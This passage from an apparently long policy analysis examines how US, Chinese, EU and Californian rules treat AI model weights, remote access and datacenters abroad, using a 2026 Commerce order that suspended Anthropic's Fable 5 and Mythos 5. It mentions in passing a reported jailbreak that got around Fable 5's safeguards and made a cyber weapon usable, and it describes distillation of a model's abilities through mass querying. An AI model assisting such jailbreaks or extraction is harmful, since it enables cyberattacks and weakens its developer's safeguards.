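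The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that the information came from an Amazon researcher, through the company's chief executive. Amazon invests in Anthropic and provides computing power for its models. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon usable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputes this, saying that a demonstration the company reviewed found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find.

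Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so it switched both models off for everyone. The shutdown was complete within hours, compared with nine days for OpenAI's in July, because the order only required Anthropic to cut off access, not to delete any weights.

The letter of 26 June applied only to Mythos 5. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes its exemption for organisations on an attached list, which also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. For the next few days, selected organisations could use the version with fewer safeguards while the public version stayed unavailable. This made sense if the government cared mainly about who was using the model, but a rule about the weights alone couldn't have distinguished between users.

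Four days later, Commerce withdrew the requirement altogether. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* reports that Anthropic had agreed to security commitments. Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes the final letter, which ended the requirement both for exports and for access by foreign nationals in the United States.

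The members of Congress had asked whether Commerce, when it issued the order, followed the review process that the law requires before it adds an emerging technology to the controls (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). In July, the head of BIS told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, S&P Global (2026) reports.

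Legion has employees in Canada and had built its platform on Fable 5. Its complaint says the order exceeded the government's powers, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion asked the court to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction. There is no known ruling, and the case may end without a decision on whether using a model counts as exporting it, because Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued.

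### Whether an answer is an export

The order relied on the idea of a "deemed export" to cover foreign nationals in the United States. Under US rules, releasing controlled technology to a foreign person on American soil counts as exporting it to that person's country. For example, an engineer who shows secret chip designs to a foreign colleague in the US has exported them. The dispute is over whether a company releases a model by letting someone send prompts to it.

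The main argument for treating access to a model as a transfer of the model is based on distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extract abilities from its models this way. The Commerce Department could argue that if users can take away much of what a model can do, giving them access is close to giving them the model.

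*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) considers a different argument, based on the model's answers. Export rules define "technology" broadly enough to include information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A working program for breaking into computers might qualify, and the model clearly does release its answers to the user.

The argument against treating remote use of a model as an export is that the user receives text, while the weights, architecture and code stay on the provider's servers. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology isn't a release, because it doesn't reveal the technology. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it also treated the remote use of cloud software as a service, not an export. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which are still on the BIS website.

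Harvard Law Review compares a chatbot's answers to object code, the form of software that computers run, which programmers produce from human-readable source code. Giving a foreign national object code in the United States isn't a deemed export, even though a skilled person could laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, a chatbot's answers shouldn't count as a controlled release just because someone could use them for distillation.

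Opponents of the order also cite the Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would give BIS power over remote access to controlled technology. The House passed it in January 2026, which suggests many members thought BIS lacked that power. The vote is weaker evidence than BIS's own opinions, because Congress sometimes passes laws just to remove doubt.

The objection seems stronger than the argument from distillation. A distilled model has different weights and often a different architecture, so it is a new model that imitates the old one, and a single answer contributes almost nothing to it. The risk of distillation would justify limits on suspicious mass querying better than a ban on every foreign user. Rozenshtein's argument about answers is more promising for a few dangerous outputs. But the order named two whole models, and most of what people asked them had nothing to do with controlled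 items.

The order had a stronger legal basis for covering Anthropic's foreign employees who worked directly with the weights. According to Harvard Law Review, that access is probably a release, and Rozenshtein calls weights the cleanest fit for export controls. But a control on weights alone wouldn't have affected ordinary users, and it could have kept away some of the researchers best able to fix the problem.

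BIS's legal basis had another problem, which would remain even if a court accepted that access is an export. One of the provisions it cited concerns military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the order applied to foreign nationals from every country.

### Deployment abroad and remote chips

On 16 October, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. Its Ministry of Commerce had consulted the country's large AI and chip companies about export controls earlier in the year, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026). AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the proposed controls would cover deploying a restricted model overseas but not using it through a website,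 app or API. Technology that developers have already made public would be exempt.

A Chinese developer could therefore serve a customer in Singapore from Shanghai without a license, but might need one to serve the same customer from a datacenter in Singapore, even though the customer would get the same answers. The distinction makes sense if the aim is to prevent theft, because only serving from Singapore puts the weights in another country. It doesn't stop foreigners from misusing the model, which was the US government's worry in June.

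Exporters of the technologies on the draft list have to register in advance until the final list takes effect, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The United States has also moved towards regulating remote use, through its export controls on chips. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since 2023, exporters have needed a license to supply advanced chips to companies with headquarters in China, even at sites in other countries. Those companies could still rent chips that belonged to someone else. In January 2026, BIS revised its policy on chip licenses for China in *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*. According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters now have to list the intended remote users from China and six other countries. They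 also have to check the datacenter's restrictions on remote access and on transfers of model weights.

A further rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license for advanced chips in datacenters that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This avoids the legal problem with the June order because the chip is a physical object that someone ships. BIS can make the license depend on who will use the chip remotely without arguing that remote use is itself an export.

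A rule about chips doesn't need to define the model. It applies in the same way whether a Chinese company uses rented chips to train one model, serve ten, or run one pipeline stage of a model whose other stages run in China. But it can't stop someone from running a stolen copy of a model on chips the rule doesn't cover.

### Records of where the weights are

AI safety laws have different aims from export controls and define a model differently. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 has special duties for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines use 10²³ training operations as a sign that a model may qualify, if it can generate text, images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk".

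The guidelines treat a developer's work on a model after its first large training run as work on the same model. The versions of GPT-4o before and after OpenAI's April 2025 update would therefore normally count as one model, although their weights differed. This suits a regulator, because otherwise every update would count as a new model and need its own paperwork.

The Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure. A voluntary code of practice, also from July 2025, is more specific about unreleased weights. Developers who sign it should keep a secure internal register of every device and location where the weights are stored, encrypt the weights in storage and in transit, and watch for copying to devices they don't manage. These duties last until the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

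For a divided model, the register may be the most useful of these measures. A developer who wanted to shut a model down would need the same list, and OpenAI's overlooked checkpoint shows how easily such a list can be incomplete. But a register of where weights are stored could miss running copies. It would also be hard to keep current during reinforcement learning, when the weights may change every few minutes. Listing the clusters that receive the updates would be more sensible than listing every version they hold.

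California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. It defines a model weight as a single number that the developer adjusts through training, much as BIS did. Large developers must publicly describe how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorized changes and transfers by insiders or outsiders. The law lets them choose the methods and doesn't require a register of where the weights are held.

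SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, which include unauthorized access to weights or their theft, but only if death or bodily injury results. If a government secretly copied a complete set of weights, the developer might therefore not have to report it under that part of the law until someone used the weights to hurt people.

### Datacenters in another country

Developers have practical reasons to put weights abroad. Some countries offer cheap power, quick permits and large subsidies, and answers arrive faster from a datacenter near the user. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build large AI datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) argues that the useful question is which work can safely be done where.

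The host government matters as much as the company that runs the site, because it may have legal powers to make the company hand over data or change how it operates. A country that hosts a large share of another's AI infrastructure can also use this dependence as leverage in a dispute. Physical attacks are another danger. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon datacenter facilities in the Middle East, cutting power and setting off fire-suppression systems that caused water damage.

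Brookings plans to compare risks by type of work, because training can happen almost anywhere, while answering questions benefits from being close to users. But moving only part of the work abroad can still send all the weights there, since remote prefill and most long-distance training need a complete copy of the weights at each site.

How the developer divides the model also determines what a host government could do with its part. If two countries each host a full replica, either government could seize a working model, but neither could shut down the other's copy. If each country hosts half of the layers, either government could seize only half a model, but it could stop the whole model by cutting power to that half. A developer who fears theft might therefore split the layers, while one who fears blackmail or war might place a full replica in each country.

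### Two cases that the rules don't settle

The table applies the rules, including the two US rules no longer in force, to two cases. In the first, a US developer runs the one-terabyte model with half of its layers in Virginia and half in the United Arab Emirates. In the second, the developer keeps the whole model in Virginia and stores an encrypted copy in the Emirates, with the only key at home. The table assumes that the model is large enough to be covered and, for the Chinese draft, that the developer is Chinese.

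| Rule | Half of the layers abroad | Encrypted copy abroad, key at home |
|---|---|---|
| US weights rule, January 2025 | Covered if read literally; no provision on partial sets | General export rules probably exempt it |
| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Foreign users covered; unclear whether half a model counts as "the model" | Probably exempt for the same reason |
| Chinese draft, October 2026 | Unclear whether this counts as deployment | Unclear, since nobody can use the copy |
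| US chip rule, November 2026 | Depends on whose work the chips do, not on the layers | Not relevant, because storage needs no AI chips |
| EU code of practice | Both sites belong in the register | The copy belongs in the register |
| California's SB 53 | Weights need protection at both sites | The copy needs protection too |

Under the 2025 rule, the first case would have depended partly on who owned the foreign datacenter. A company headquartered in the United States could have used the exception for its own site in the Emirates if it met the security conditions. The exception didn't cover sending the weights to an Emirati company. The rule distinguished between developers and providers, but it made no distinction between half of a model and all of it.

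If the model were trained in both countries, the layers in the Emirates would start as random numbers and gain their values there, so nobody would send their finished weights out of the United States. BIS partly anticipated this by extending the rule to weights produced abroad with controlled US chips, which means that sending those weights on to a third country could need a license. But the rule has no provision for a model produced half in one country and half in another, or for deciding whether exchanging activations during training counts as exporting the result.

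In the second case, the answer depends on general US export rules from 2016. They don't treat storing unclassified technology abroad as an export if the owner encrypts it end to end to a high standard, keeps the key from third parties and doesn't deliberately store it in certain countries, including China and Russia. Sending the key abroad generally needs the same permission as sending the technology itself. The developer therefore has to consider whether it needs permission when it wants to run the model abroad, rather than when it stores the encrypted file there.

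The transfer is harder to classify if the developer sends the key only to a hardware enclave in the Emirates. The weights would then be usable abroad, but no foreign person would have seen them. The 2016 rules don't mention such enclaves, so BIS would have to decide whether the developer had exported the weights or only moved them to another machine of its own.
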